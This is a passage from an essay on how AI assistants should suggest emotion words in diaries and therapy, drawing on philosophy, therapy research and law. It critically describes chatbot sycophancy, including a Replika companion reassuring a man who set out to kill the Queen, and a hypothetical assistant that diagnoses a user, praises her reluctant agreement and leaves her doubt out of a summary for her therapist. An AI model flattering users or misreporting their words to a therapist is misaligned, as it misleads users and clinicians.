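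Of these measurements, the meaning-making score comes closest to capturing how a person understands their own life over time. One participant wrote, "Now, I phrase my problems in a more solution-focused way." Another had started keeping a journal outside the sessions about career paths they had never considered. The conversations seem to have influenced both participants beyond the text they produced there.

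The study can't establish that the chatbot's wording caused any of this, because it had no control group and people who join a study when distressed often feel better a few weeks later anyway. Reflecting regularly in a blank notebook might have helped just as much. The participant who now phrased problems differently partly credited typing out worries each week, which "forced me to organize my thoughts".

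Growing overlap between a person's vocabulary and the chatbot's also has more than one possible explanation. Any two partners who discuss the same job or marriage for a month will share more words, and a chatbot that restates what people tell it will pick up their words as well as supply its own. Fan and Liu report that people who found the chatbot more empathic also overlapped with it more (r = 0.44), but with only 16 participants, the correlation is not significant on the usual two-sided test.

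It's also unclear how long the change in meaning-making lasted. Fan and Liu place the second questionnaire in week 6 when they describe their method, but in week 4 when they report their results. If it was week 6, scores were still higher two weeks after the last conversation, but if it was week 4, people may still have been talking to the chatbot twice a week when they filled it in.

Research on MindScape, a journaling tool that bases its prompts on the user's smartphone data, shows that what people write in a diary can be only loosely related to what they do later. People who used it for eight weeks reported better well-being. *Not All Nudges Land* (2026) reanalysed 369 of the entries against phone data from the following days. No single feature of the text predicted an improvement in behaviour, and entries that stated an intention were not reliably followed by more improvement than others.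 For example, a woman who writes that she will be firmer with her mother may handle their next call no differently.

### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies randomly assigned people to different AI wordings for their own feelings and later measured how they understood those feelings. A search of computer-science preprints from June 2025 onwards found no study that did. The search did not cover older papers or medical journals, so such a study may exist there.

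Each of the studies has some of the necessary parts:

| Study | Did AI supply wording? | Random comparison | Closest measure of self-understanding | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Yes, a full rewrite | None | Whether the text fits the current self | Same session |
| Bui and colleagues | Yes, in the co-writing groups | Co-writing or questions | None | Same session |
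| Kang and colleagues | No, only questions | Questions or writing alone | Understanding of a character | After two weeks |
| Singh and colleagues | A list of emotions, and chatbot replies in 20 entries | None | None | During about a week |
| Fan and Liu | Yes, in conversation | None | Meaning-making | Week 4 or week 6 |

The experiments by Hollis and colleagues on bodily arousal and by Fu and colleagues on career summaries gave people differently worded descriptions of themselves. Neither used a diary or tested whether a change in self-understanding lasted.

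The missing experiment would also need a different design from Kang and colleagues' study. Having each person write both with and without AI requires fewer participants, but it works best when the effect stops as soon as the help does. In the actors' study, the effects on burden, confidence and motivation appeared to carry over into the next period, so the researchers had to discard the later data for those measures. If AI wording changes how people understand their feelings, that change should carry over too. Researchers would therefore need to keep each person in one group throughout and recruit many more than 29 people.

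## Who has the authority to say what a person feels

Even if the missing experiment showed that suggested wording changes what people believe about their feelings, it wouldn't show that the suggestions had wronged anyone. Friends, novels and therapists also change how people understand themselves, and people often welcome this. Whether an assistant's influence is objectionable depends partly on who is entitled to say what a person feels.

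### Authority without infallibility

When the woman tells her sister that she felt guilty after the call, her sister will normally believe her. Philosophers call the special standing of such statements first-person authority. McGeer (2007), in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, describes it as a default presumption that what a person sincerely says about her own mind is true. To challenge the woman's account, her sister would need much of the woman's behaviour to suggest that she felt something else, and some explanation of the mistake, such as that the woman is ashamed of being angry with her mother.

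People with this authority can still be wrong about their feelings, sometimes because they believed what someone else told them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, Kate trusts her therapist's insight, so she believes him when he wrongly says that she distrusts her mother. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who becomes convinced they are angry because a usually reliable friend says so, but the friend is lying to hide her own anger. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007) that people make gross errors even about their current emotional experience.

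If people are so fallible about their own feelings, better evidence can't be the only reason for others to defer to them. McGeer borrows Moran's thought experiment about a person who observes her own mind perfectly but can't influence it. She would be an ideal witness to her anger but have no more say over it than a mind-reader would. McGeer concludes that authority comes from a person's ability to shape her attitudes and answer for them. When the woman says she feels guilty, she takes on a responsibility to act accordingly or explain why she doesn't. If she then spends a week complaining about her mother, she can take the claim back as part of exercising that authority.

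Woollard (2026), in *First-Person Authority over Gender*, separates three kinds of authority that also help with feelings:

- **Metaphysical authority** means that a person's claim makes itself true. This is rare for feelings, since a person can sincerely say that she is angry when she isn't.
- **Epistemic authority** means that her claim is the best evidence others have. The woman usually has it, though less clearly if her sister heard her shouting down the phone.
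- **Ethical authority** means that others owe her a certain respect for her claim. Her sister may think she is angry, and may tell her so, but shouldn't write "angry" in her diary.

Woollard argues that none of the three kinds of authority is absolute for gender, and the same seems true for feelings. For a diary, ethical authority matters most. The woman is entitled to decide how her diary describes her feelings, even if she describes them badly, just as a patient is entitled to make a poor decision about her own operation.

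Letting her edit the text may not be enough to respect this. Woollard discusses a case from the philosopher Gus Turyn in which Dana uses the right pronouns for Chris, who is nonbinary, while privately believing that Chris is a man. Turyn thinks something is still wrong despite Dana's politeness. Private doubt about a feeling is often harmless, but an app could do something similar to Dana if it let the woman change "guilty" to "angry" on the page and still counted the day as guilt in its mood chart.

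### The autonomy objection

Critics of suggested wording can argue as follows:

1. A person has the authority to settle how her feelings are described.
2. Suggestions can carry interpretations that she would not have reached on her own.
3. She often doesn't notice their influence.
4. So accepting suggestions can weaken her authority without her consent.

Premise 2 is hard to deny, since "off" contained neither guilt nor a boundary. Premise 3 rests mainly on the opinion experiments, in which most participants denied that a biased assistant had influenced them, and nobody has tested it for feelings in a diary. The main dispute is whether the conclusion follows, because people pick up interpretations from others all the time without seeming to lose any authority.

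One reply is that all emotion words are borrowed. The woman learned "guilty" as a child from people who used it about her and themselves, and McGeer holds that people need such shared standards to speak with authority about their feelings at all. But she also learned "angry" and "worried" growing up, and could choose among these words herself, whereas the assistant chose one of them for her on this particular Sunday.

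Defenders can also say that the woman's endorsement is enough, since nobody forced her to press Tab and a politician who reads out a speechwriter's line makes it her own. How much her endorsement proves depends on what she did before pressing Tab. Writers in the autocomplete studies often accepted sentences merely because they weren't wrong. If she would have accepted "I felt angry that Mum asked again" just as readily, her acceptance is little evidence of how she would describe the feeling herself.

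The hardest objection to answer is that friends also suggest words for what someone feels. A woman's sister might tell her, "You sound guilty," and nobody would call that a threat to her autonomy. An AI's suggestion differs from a friend's in four ways, some more important than others.

A model that too often labels people's feelings as guilt affects everyone who uses it, perhaps every evening, while a sister who does the same affects only a handful of people.

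**Sameness.** If her sister hears guilt and a colleague hears anger, the woman has to think about which of them is right. Different assistants are less likely to disagree, because language models rate emotions similarly. *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?* (Kim, 2026) reports a comparison between a language model's stories and 351,734 stories that people had told about their relationships. The range of emotional expression was about 1.7 times smaller in the model's stories. This does not show whether the range of people who use such models also narrows.

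**Apparent objectivity.** The woman knows that her sister usually takes their mother's side, and she can allow for it. Osler argues that people respond to a chatbot partly as another person and partly as an impartial instrument, so they may trust its interpretations more than a friend's. But its training data contain prejudices and conventional ideas about a normal life, which are harder to spot when they seem to come from neutral analysis.

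**Unequal influence.** The woman can argue with her sister, persuade her and hold her to what she said last month. She has no such influence over the company that decides how her assistant writes. Osler retells an example from the philosopher Robert Clowes about Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who saves his favourite places in New York in an app. After an update, the free version replaces them with popular tourist spots, and Otto doesn't know that anything has changed. A company could likewise change the words a diary assistant uses for emotions without users noticing.

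Assistants have one advantage over relatives, which is that people sometimes accept a relative's account of them to keep the peace, whereas deleting an app's sentence offends nobody. The four differences are good reasons to hold assistants to a higher standard than friends, but they don't show that every accepted suggestion weakens a person's authority. A suggestion weakens it when it replaces her own judgement, but it can also prompt her to judge for herself.

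### Deference, gaslighting and flattery

If this became a habit, it would amount to Byrne's narrative deference, in which someone else has the greater say over an important part of a person's story. Byrne's main examples involve gaps in memory. A woman who has seizures may depend on her partner to tell her how she behaves beforehand and to help her make sense of what she felt. This can help her greatly, but it becomes risky if his version is wrong or she gradually stops trusting her own.

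Unlike the partner, a chatbot wasn't there. Osler accepts that it can't supply forgotten events in this way, but thinks that people may still defer to its interpretations of events they remember. The woman would be deferring if she regularly trusted her diary over her own memory, for example by deciding that the word "guilty" must be right even though she remembered wanting to slam the phone down. Accepting one sentence about guilt isn't enough to count as deferring.

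Gaslighting is more hostile. *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting* (Spear, 2020) describes it as trying to gain control over someone by undermining her view of herself as an independent judge. The philosopher Regina Fabry describes a narrative form that attacks a person's ability to tell her own story. The gaslighter may question her memory of events, her grasp of how they fit together, or her right to use a certain concept, for example by insisting that she doesn't know what harassment is.

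Fabry treats gaslighting as deliberate. Osler broadens the term to cover photo apps, which can set pictures of family Christmases to sentimental music and so suggest a loving family. Someone who remembers an abusive relationship might begin to doubt her memory after seeing such albums. Osler doesn't extend the term to chatbots, and it is misleading for software that nobody designed to make people doubt themselves, though such software could still have that effect. An assistant that responded to "I was angry" with "Your recent entries suggest that this was guilt" would come much closer to causing such doubt than one that completed a vague sentence.

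Osler also has the opposite worry, that a chatbot can leave the narrator with too much control. She writes that her sister would agree that she is bossy but raise an eyebrow if she claimed to be quiet. Chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them, so they are less likely to challenge such claims. Osler's extreme case is Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested in 2021 after he set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin, and his Replika chatbot "girlfriend" reassured him of his abilities. Doctors later diagnosed him with psychosis.

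Deference and flattery can combine, even though they seem opposed. Suppose the woman hints to a chatbot that her mother asks too much of her. The chatbot turns the hint into a confident account of a daughter learning to protect herself, and she accepts this as an outside opinion. She has then deferred to a version of her own first thought, and nobody has asked what her mother wanted.

### The argument from the limits of measurement

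Kim uses the term affective sovereignty for people's right to remain the final interpreters of their own emotions. In *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, Inoshita (2026) tries to derive this right from what emotion-reading software can't measure.

The argument starts with readers. Suppose a large number of people each choose one emotion word for the woman's entry. Inoshita calls the spread of their answers its "meaning distribution". Let $\theta_c$ be the share of all possible readers who would choose the word $c$. Any single label then disagrees with at least this share of them:

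$$e = 1 - \max_c \theta_c$$

If half would choose "guilty" and half "angry", $e$ is 0.5. Asking more readers won't make the split disappear, so Inoshita calls it irreducible.

Small groups also tend to hide such splits. One measure of disagreement, $D$, is the chance that two readers picked at random choose different words, which is 0.5 here. When researchers calculate it from the shares $\hat{\theta}_n$ they observe among $n$ readers, it is on average too low:

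$$\mathbb{E}[D(\hat{\theta}_n)] \leq D(\theta)$$

With five readers, the average is 0.4, and about one time in sixteen all five choose the same word.

Inoshita concludes that a model's high confidence in "guilty" doesn't show that it has captured the range of meanings the entry could have. If a system can't in principle recover a quantity, nobody should treat its output as the final word. A scale that measures whole grams, for example, can't measure a difference of half a gram. The woman has the final say because she has the best access to her own history, goals and circumstances.

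The statistics are sound, but they don't support the conclusion well, because a disagreement that can't be reduced can still be measured. Tossing a fair coin a thousand times doesn't make the next toss easier to predict, but it does show that the coin is fair. In the same way, a thousand readers would show quite precisely how opinion splits over the woman's entry. Recruiting that many readers for each diary entry is impractical, but Inoshita's principle is about what a system can't do even in theory.

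A more serious difficulty is that the distribution shows how readers would label the entry, while the dispute is about what she feels. She might have been plainly furious on Sunday even though readers split evenly over "off". Readers might also all agree on "guilty" and be wrong. She can't predict how a thousand strangers would label her entry any better than the app can, so the principle alone gives her no advantage. The argument really depends on her access to the context, which would count in her favour without any of the statistics.

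Inoshita allows software limited authority where the irreducible disagreement is negligible. Kim replies in *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap* (2026) that even highly reliable predictions don't give a system authority over the meaning of a person's emotional life. Kim's position fits McGeer's account better than Inoshita's does, because in McGeer's account a person's authority doesn't depend on being the most accurate observer.

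Kim proposes building the right into software, so that it can withhold a judgement and let users contest it. In simulations, a score measuring how far a system overrode its users' interpretations fell from 32.4% to 14.1%. Kim had planned a study with 48 people but not yet run it. The score also fits diaries imperfectly. In *When Good Design Becomes the Problem*, Kim acknowledges that overriding what someone says differs from smoothly editing it, and replacing "off" with "guilty" looks more like editing.

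Inoshita's practical proposals are worth keeping even if the derivation fails. They would require companies to tell users which emotion the software attributed to them and how confidently, and to let users correct or reject that label.

### When people need words from others

Lacking a word for a feeling can also weaken a person's authority to say what they feel, so supplying no words may not be the safest choice for assistants, even though the autonomy objection makes it sound that way.

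The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term epistemic injustice for wronging someone "specifically in her capacity as a knower" (quoted in Spear). One kind, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when people can't make sense of their own experience because those with more power have shaped the shared concepts. Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of a professor's unwanted sexual advances. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could only say that she had left for personal reasons. She later met other women with similar experiences, and together they settled on the name "sexual harassment".

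Before that, Wood had the right to describe what had happened to her but few words to do it with. The new phrase came partly from other people and gave her more authority. An assistant could do the same for someone who has never heard the words for what she is going through, perhaps because she has nobody she can safely ask.

However, a language model can only do this reliably once the words are in circulation. If one had existed in 1974, it would probably have suggested "flirting" or "a misunderstanding" to Wood, since people were using those terms. Where a whole society lacks a concept, fluent suggestions could make the gap harder to notice.

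People with alexithymia, a marked difficulty in identifying and describing feelings, may know all the words for emotions but can't easily tell which one applies. Someone with alexithymia may notice a tight chest and not know whether he is frightened, angry or unwell. An open question such as "How did that make you feel?" requires him to do exactly what he finds difficult, while a few suggested words at least give him something to consider.

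People writing in a second language often know what they feel and lack only the English word for it. A Polish woman might say that she has *żal* towards her mother, a hurt that mixes sorrow with reproach. "Resentment" is too hostile, and "sadness" leaves out the reproach. If an assistant offers her both, along with "hurt", she can compare each with the Polish word, reject any that don't fit, and perhaps combine two of them. The man with alexithymia needs suggestions more but is less able to tell when one is wrong.

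### Three tests for acceptable influence

Since both supplying and withholding words can weaken a person's authority, it makes more sense to ask how a suggestion influences her than whether it does. The autonomy objection is strongest when she had no real chance to say no, when she wouldn't stand by the interpretation, or when she misunderstood where it came from. Each of these suggests a test:

1. **Could she easily refuse?** A delete key is not enough. She has to notice that the wording is a suggestion, have time to consider it, and be able to think of an alternative.
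2. **Would she still endorse the wording later?** The best moment to ask is when she is rested and has thought about the event again without rereading the sentence.
3. **Would she mind knowing how the assistant produced it?** If she would feel misled on learning what the assistant knew, or what its developers had trained it to achieve, her acceptance depended on a misunderstanding.

None of these tests depends on whether the word is true, because a person's authority includes the freedom to describe herself badly. A suggestion could pass all three tests and still be wrong, and her sister's blunt "You're furious" might be accurate even though it fails the first.

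The woman's diary entry gives a mixed result. She could easily delete the sentence, but the assistant showed her a single, complete interpretation at the end of a tiring day. If she accepted it because it read well, it doesn't clearly pass the first test. The second test depends on what she remembers on Monday. If she remembers the silence after she said no and wanting to ring back and apologise, she will probably stand by "guilty". She might still drop "setting a boundary", in which case only part of the sentence would pass.

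For the third, she would have to learn that the assistant had no information about the call beyond her six words and had continued them plausibly. This shouldn't trouble her if she recognised her own feeling in the sentence, but it would if she had thought the assistant had detected something. As the example stands, the suggestion was reasonable to show her, but her pressing Tab didn't establish what she felt.

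Suppose a man with alexithymia writes, "Stomach bad again. Didn't go to Mark's birthday." His assistant suggests, "I felt anxious about seeing everyone, so I stayed at home." He wants this kind of help and wouldn't mind learning that the wording was a guess based on what people often write, so the suggestion easily passes the third test.

The other two tests work less well for him. He can delete the sentence, but he has little sense of what he feels to compare it with. A week later he may still say he was anxious, but perhaps only because the assistant gave him that word and no other. His later agreement could result from the influence that the test is meant to assess.

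Withholding the word "anxious" would leave him with a stomach ache and no idea what it meant. He needs evidence that doesn't depend on the suggestion, such as when the pain comes. If it comes before every large gathering, "anxious" is more likely to be right. If it comes only before he sees Mark, he might ask himself whether Mark has done something to annoy him. If it follows every meal with milk in it, he should see a doctor. Until he knows, it would be fairer to write "perhaps I was anxious" than "I felt anxious".

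## How an assistant should name feelings in therapeutic settings

Therapists had to decide how firmly to name clients' feelings long before AI assistants existed. Some mostly restate what the client has said, some guess at feelings the client hasn't mentioned, and some propose a different way of seeing the situation. In the 1980s and 1990s, some did serious harm by pressing their own interpretations on clients.

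### Checking a word with the client

The psychologist Carl Rogers, who developed client-centred therapy from the 1940s, made reflection of feeling famous as a technique in which the therapist tentatively restates what the client seems to feel, and the client can correct it. If the woman with the diary told a therapist that she had felt "off" since her mother's call, the therapist might answer, "Something about that call is still with you," and wait for her to respond.

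Many trainees learned reflection as a formula, and some practised by picking the "correct" reflection from a multiple-choice list. Rogers came to dislike the term for this reason. In a passage reproduced by the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy, he explains that he was trying to find out whether he understood the client's inner world as the client was experiencing it. Wilkins, who writes about person-centred therapy, finds the same implicit question, "have I got that right?", behind most of what such therapists say.

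Rogers (1986) writes in *Client centered therapy* that a therapist working at her best can also go beyond what the client has said and clarify meanings just below the client's awareness.

Rogers's essay *Empathic: An Unappreciated Way of Being* (1975) gives an example of checking a suggested feeling with the person. A man in a group kept making vaguely negative remarks about his father. The facilitator suggested that he might be angry, but the man didn't think so. The facilitator then asked whether he was dissatisfied, and he said doubtfully that perhaps he was. When the facilitator tried "disappointed", the man agreed at once and added that he had been disappointed since childhood because his father was not a strong person.

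If the facilitator had stopped at "dissatisfied", he would have settled on the wrong word, even though the man had agreed to it. He carried on because he noticed the man's doubt.

Rogers drew on Eugene Gendlin, a philosopher and therapist who had worked with him, to explain what the man was checking the words against. Gendlin thought that people have a bodily sense of a whole situation, which he called a felt sense, before they can put it into words. In his method, called focusing, the client attends to this sense, waits for a word or image, and repeats it to herself to see whether it fits. The woman might try "guilty" and notice no change, then try "cornered" and feel her shoulders drop.

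Gendlin took such a release as a sign that the word was right. But in affect labeling experiments, unrelated words have sometimes calmed people too, so relief may not show that a word fits. There is better evidence that "disappointed" fit the man, because he could immediately say what had disappointed him and since when.

Research on outcomes supports empathy in general more than it supports naming feelings. Elliott and colleagues (2018) pooled 82 samples with about 6,000 clients and found that clients of more empathic therapists tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.28). Some of this correlation may exist because clients who are getting better see their therapists as more understanding. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (2023), by Elliott and a different group of colleagues, found virtually no relation between how often therapists used reflections and how well their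 clients did. The paper recommended instead studying the whole sequence in which a therapist offers a reflection, the client confirms or rejects it, and the therapist adjusts it.

So an assistant that produces many polished reflections has copied the part of Rogers's method with the least evidence behind it.

### Adding meaning on purpose

William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing to help people change habits such as heavy drinking. The method uses two kinds of reflection. A simple reflection stays close to what the client said ("You haven't felt right since she rang"). A complex reflection adds a meaning or feeling the client hasn't stated ("You're worried that you hurt her"). Under one widely used scoring system for the method, about half of a good practitioner's reflections should be complex.

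Practitioners learn to understate feelings when they guess. If a therapist says "You're furious with your mother," a client who is angry may deny it, whereas "You're a bit annoyed with her" lets the client say she is more than annoyed. Therapists also usually phrase reflections as statements and let their voices fall at the end, because a question can put people on the defensive. A text-based assistant has no tone of voice to soften a statement, so it has to put its uncertainty into words.

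In motivational interviewing, therapists steer clients by choosing which remarks to reflect, favouring those in which the client argues for change. This is easier to justify when a client wants help with drinking than when she wants to know what she feels about her mother. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Lundahl and colleagues found that the method had a small advantage over weak comparisons such as a waiting list (0.28 standard deviations) and no reliable advantage over other specific treatments. The trials they analysed tested the whole method, so the results don't show what complex reflections contribute.

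In cognitive therapy, proposing alternative wording is part of the treatment. A client writes down a thought such as "I'm a selfish daughter", lists the evidence for and against it, and arrives at a more balanced thought. Cuijpers and colleagues (2023) pooled 409 trials of cognitive behaviour therapy for depression and found that the treatment as a whole reduced symptoms by 0.79 standard deviations more than control conditions did, though hardly more than other psychotherapies.

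Therapists can suggest a more balanced thought or ask questions until the client finds one. Braun and colleagues (2015) studied 55 people in cognitive therapy for depression. When a therapist used more of this questioning than usual with a client, the client's symptoms tended to improve more by the next session, by about 1.5 points on a 63-point scale. This is only a correlation, and clients may be easier to question in weeks when they are already recovering. Still, the finding gives assistants for cognitive reframing some reason to ask questions before they rewrite, especially since participants in the reframing study by Yang and colleagues felt better but found that the rewritten text fitted them less well.

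### When therapists suggested too much

In the 1980s and 1990s, some therapists believed that problems such as depression and eating disorders were often signs of childhood sexual abuse that the client had repressed. They looked for the missing memories with hypnosis, guided imagery and dream interpretation.

In *Creating False Memories* (1997), the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus describes how a church counsellor in Missouri led a young woman, Beth Rutherford, to form false memories in 1992. Rutherford came to remember that her father, a clergyman, had raped her regularly and that she had twice been pregnant by him. Her father had to resign. A medical examination later showed that she was still a virgin and had never been pregnant. She sued the counsellor and received a $1 million settlement in 1996.

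There were other cases like hers, although it is hard to say how many. Patihis and Pendergrast (2019) surveyed 2,326 US adults, and 5% reported that during therapy they had recovered memories of abuse that they hadn't had before. People whose therapists had discussed the possibility of repressed abuse were 20 times as likely to report this as people whose therapists had not. Some of these memories may be true, and some clients probably raised the subject themselves. But experiments show that suggestion alone can produce false memories, at least of less terrible events. Scoboria and colleagues (2017) re-examined 423 reports from eight studies in which researchers suggested invented childhood events to participants, and classed about 30% as false memories.

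An assistant that suggests "guilty" after a user's difficult phone call is doing something far milder than recovered-memory therapists did. It proposes a feeling rather than a crime, and it doesn't use hypnosis. But it could repeat three of their mistakes on a smaller scale. They started from vague complaints with many possible causes, offered one explanation, and took the client's growing conviction as proof. Some also treated a client's denial as a sign of repression, so nothing the client said could count against the theory. An assistant would be doing the same if it answered "I don't think it's guilt" with "Guilt can be hard to admit."

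### What an assistant lacks

A therapist who says "You sound guilty" can watch how the client reacts. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) lists body language, tone, speech rhythm and facial expressions among the cues professionals use, along with the client's history and circumstances. Most chatbots process only words. An app can time a 40-second silence, but it can't tell whether the user is crying, thinking or answering the door. If Rogers's group had met by text message, the facilitator might have read "Well, yes, perhaps" as agreement.

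Therapists miss disagreement even when they meet clients in person. David Rennie interviewed 14 clients about their sessions for a 1994 study and found that they often kept criticism to themselves out of deference to the therapist. People may find it easier to contradict software because they needn't worry about offending it, but they may be less inclined to contradict it if they think it has understood them.

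Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans who had experienced a chatbot as empathic. Participants felt understood when a chatbot did more than repeat their words, for instance by remembering details or recognising feelings they had not stated. Almost all called the empathy a programmed simulation, and most thought a chatbot couldn't share their emotions or care about them. They still told chatbots more sensitive things than they otherwise would have.

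The researchers recruited only people who had already perceived empathy in a chatbot, and they didn't check whether it had named those people's feelings correctly. A user who is unsure what she feels can't easily check this either. The result suggests that users can credit a model with insight when it makes a plausible guess, and may then trust its next guess more.

### Laws and professional advice

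In August 2025, Illinois restricted the use of AI in therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* says licensed professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, recommend treatment without their review, or "detect emotions or mental states". They also may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes interacting with them directly for the purpose of "understanding or reflecting their thoughts, emotions, or experiences". A therapist in Illinois therefore can't have a chatbot reflect clients' feelings back to them, even tentatively. The state department that enforces the Act can fine violators up to $10,000 (IDFPR, 2025).

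The Act allows AI to prepare client records, including therapy notes, if the professional takes full responsibility for them. Before software records or transcribes a session, the client must be told in writing what the software is for and must consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. The Act doesn't define "detect emotions". If a client says "I've felt off" and the software's note says "client felt guilty", the software has arguably detected an emotion rather than just recorded what the client said.

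The Act is less clear about apps that people use on their own. It bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and its definition of therapy covers any service to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health. It exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. A diary app might qualify for this exemption, but its developer would be unwise to advertise it as a treatment for anxiety.

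The American Psychological Association's advisory is broader and has no legal force. It recommends using chatbots and wellness apps only to supplement care from a qualified professional. It also warns that many chatbots tend to agree with users, which can reinforce distorted thinking, whereas therapists learn when to support a client and when to challenge them. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* similarly advises caution with emotional validation and mirroring.

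Many therapy clients already use AI. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that 39% of psychologists surveyed in April 2026 had talked with patients who had used AI to diagnose themselves. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had noticed or discussed that patients felt supported or validated. Only about 6% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, so those with strong views may be overrepresented. The association also published a guide for users in 2026. According to eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health*, the guide considers AI suitable for uses such as organising one's thoughts and preparing for appointments.

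### What developers ask of their models

AI companies also publish guidelines for how their models should behave. These describe intentions, and models don't always follow them.

Anthropic released a new version of the guidelines for its Claude models in January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to avoid flattery, express no more confidence than it has, and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. They accept that people may rely on Claude for emotional support, as long as it also shows that it cares about their having other sources of support. They don't want it to recommend professional help automatically whenever someone mentions emotions, because learning this rule might teach it to protect itself instead of helping the person.

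Two examples in Anthropic's constitution for Claude apply almost directly to naming feelings. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so offering only one could take the request too literally. The constitution also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best reply for all of them, because many people send it similar messages. If 1,000 people typed "I've felt off since Mum's call", some would feel guilty, but others would be angry, worried or ill. Replying "You feel guilty" would mislead many of them, while asking what had stayed with them from the call would suit nearly everyone.

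OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to flatter users, to express uncertainty and to give people the information they need to make their own decisions. It has revised the document at least twice since summer 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update on how models should handle false or unsupported premises and make their limits clear. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a revision on 29 October reorganised the guidance around five values, including human agency and care, and dropped most of the detailed advice on style.

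On the same day, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for users on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same.

These rules and guidelines cover who may provide therapy, as well as honesty, flattery and danger. They contain little guidance on which words an assistant should use for a client's feelings, so norms for that have to come mainly from therapists' practice and experiments on suggestion.

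### Norms for naming a client's feelings

The norms below apply when a person uses an assistant in therapy or for a similar purpose, such as an exercise between sessions. None of them is based on a trial that compared ways of naming feelings and measured how well clients did afterward.

An assistant should start with the client's own words. If a client writes that she feels "off", the assistant should also say "off" at first. Her word shows how much she knows so far, and a more specific one could lead her away from what she was about to say. The evidence for this is indirect but fairly good. The experiments on false feedback and opinion shift show that supplied wording can change what people report and believe. But only repeating the client's words can seem mechanical, and a client with alexithymia may need some words to choose from. The assistant should therefore ask about the event before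 it proposes a feeling, and propose one when the client asks or seems stuck.

**The assistant should offer guesses as guesses, and offer more than one.** "Perhaps you felt guilty" is more honest than "You felt guilty", since the assistant doesn't know. That is reason enough to hedge, but there is little evidence that hedging protects anyone from being influenced. In the opinion experiments, even an explicit warning about bias didn't reduce the shift in people's opinions. Naming two or three quite different feelings probably helps more, because it gives the client a reason to search her memory for more than one, though nobody has tested this with feelings either. The assistant should also choose milder words when unsure, as practitioners of motivational interviewing do, because overstatement seemed to influence people more than understatement in the symptom experiments.

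Cognitive reframing needs a partial exception, since its purpose is to offer an interpretation the client doesn't yet hold. The assistant can suggest "I can refuse Mum and still love her", but it should present this as an alternative to consider and keep the client's original thought beside it.

**An assistant should invite correction and accept it.** "Is that right?" makes it easy to say yes, so "What would be a better word?" is a more useful question. If the client rejects "guilty", the assistant should drop the word and not bring it up the next day as a pattern it has noticed. Therapists of several schools agree that a therapist should check such wording with the client, and Rennie's interviews suggest that clients won't always volunteer a correction. The reason to accept her answer is mainly ethical, because she has authority over how to describe her feelings. Recovered-memory therapy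 shows the harm that can result when a therapist ignores that authority. An assistant can also check too often. A client who has just found the word that fits shouldn't have to defend it, and Askell and colleagues count needless clarifying questions among the faults they want Claude to avoid.

**An assistant should avoid diagnostic labels.** "Trauma response" and "anxious attachment" sound like descriptions but imply causes. To diagnose depression, a clinician has to ask how long the symptoms have lasted and how much they disrupt the person's life, and consider physical illness. One message seldom contains any of this information. The evidence that labels do harm is mixed, as the trial of online depression screening showed. The stronger reason to avoid them is that the assistant would usually be guessing. It can still say that three weeks of bad sleep are worth discussing with a doctor, and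 it can use a diagnostic term if the client has that diagnosis and uses the term herself.

**Summaries and records should keep the client's wording.** A therapist who reads "guilt about setting boundaries" may plan the next session around guilt, without knowing that the client's word was "off". The effect of such rewording on treatment is unknown, but avoiding it takes almost no effort. A summary can quote the client and separately mark any word the assistant suggested, noting whether the client chose it, corrected it or merely left it in. The therapist's interpretation belongs in the notes under the therapist's name.

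### One phone call, two conversations

Suppose a therapist has asked a woman to use an app between sessions, in a place where the law allows it. On Sunday night she types, "I've felt off since Mum's call. Can't sleep."

In a bad exchange, the assistant replies that she feels guilty for setting a healthy boundary, which is a common trauma response in people with controlling parents. The assistant has named an emotion, diagnosed her and judged her mother, whom it knows nothing about. She answers, "I suppose so," and the assistant praises her self-awareness. The summary for her therapist leaves out that answer, which was the only sign of doubt, and reads, "Client reports guilt and trauma symptoms related to her mother."

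In a better exchange, the assistant writes, "You've felt off since the call, and now you can't sleep. What about it has stayed with you?" She answers that her mother went quiet after she said no, and that she keeps thinking about the silence. The assistant replies, "I can't tell what that silence was like for you. Some people would feel guilty, others hurt or angry. Is it any of those, or something else?" She types, "Not guilty, more like I'm waiting to be told off."

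The assistant asks whether she would like to keep that phrase for her therapist, and she says yes. The summary reads, "Since Sunday's call with her mother: 'waiting to be told off'. Considered 'guilty' and rejected it." Her phrase matches none of the words the assistant offered, and her therapist can ask about it, for example by asking who used to tell her off.

### When wording may conceal danger

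Tentative language is a mistake when a client may be in danger. Someone who writes "I just want everything to stop" may be exhausted by work, or may be thinking about suicide. An assistant that replies "It sounds as though you need a rest" has assumed the less serious meaning without any evidence for it. The assistant should ask directly, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?"

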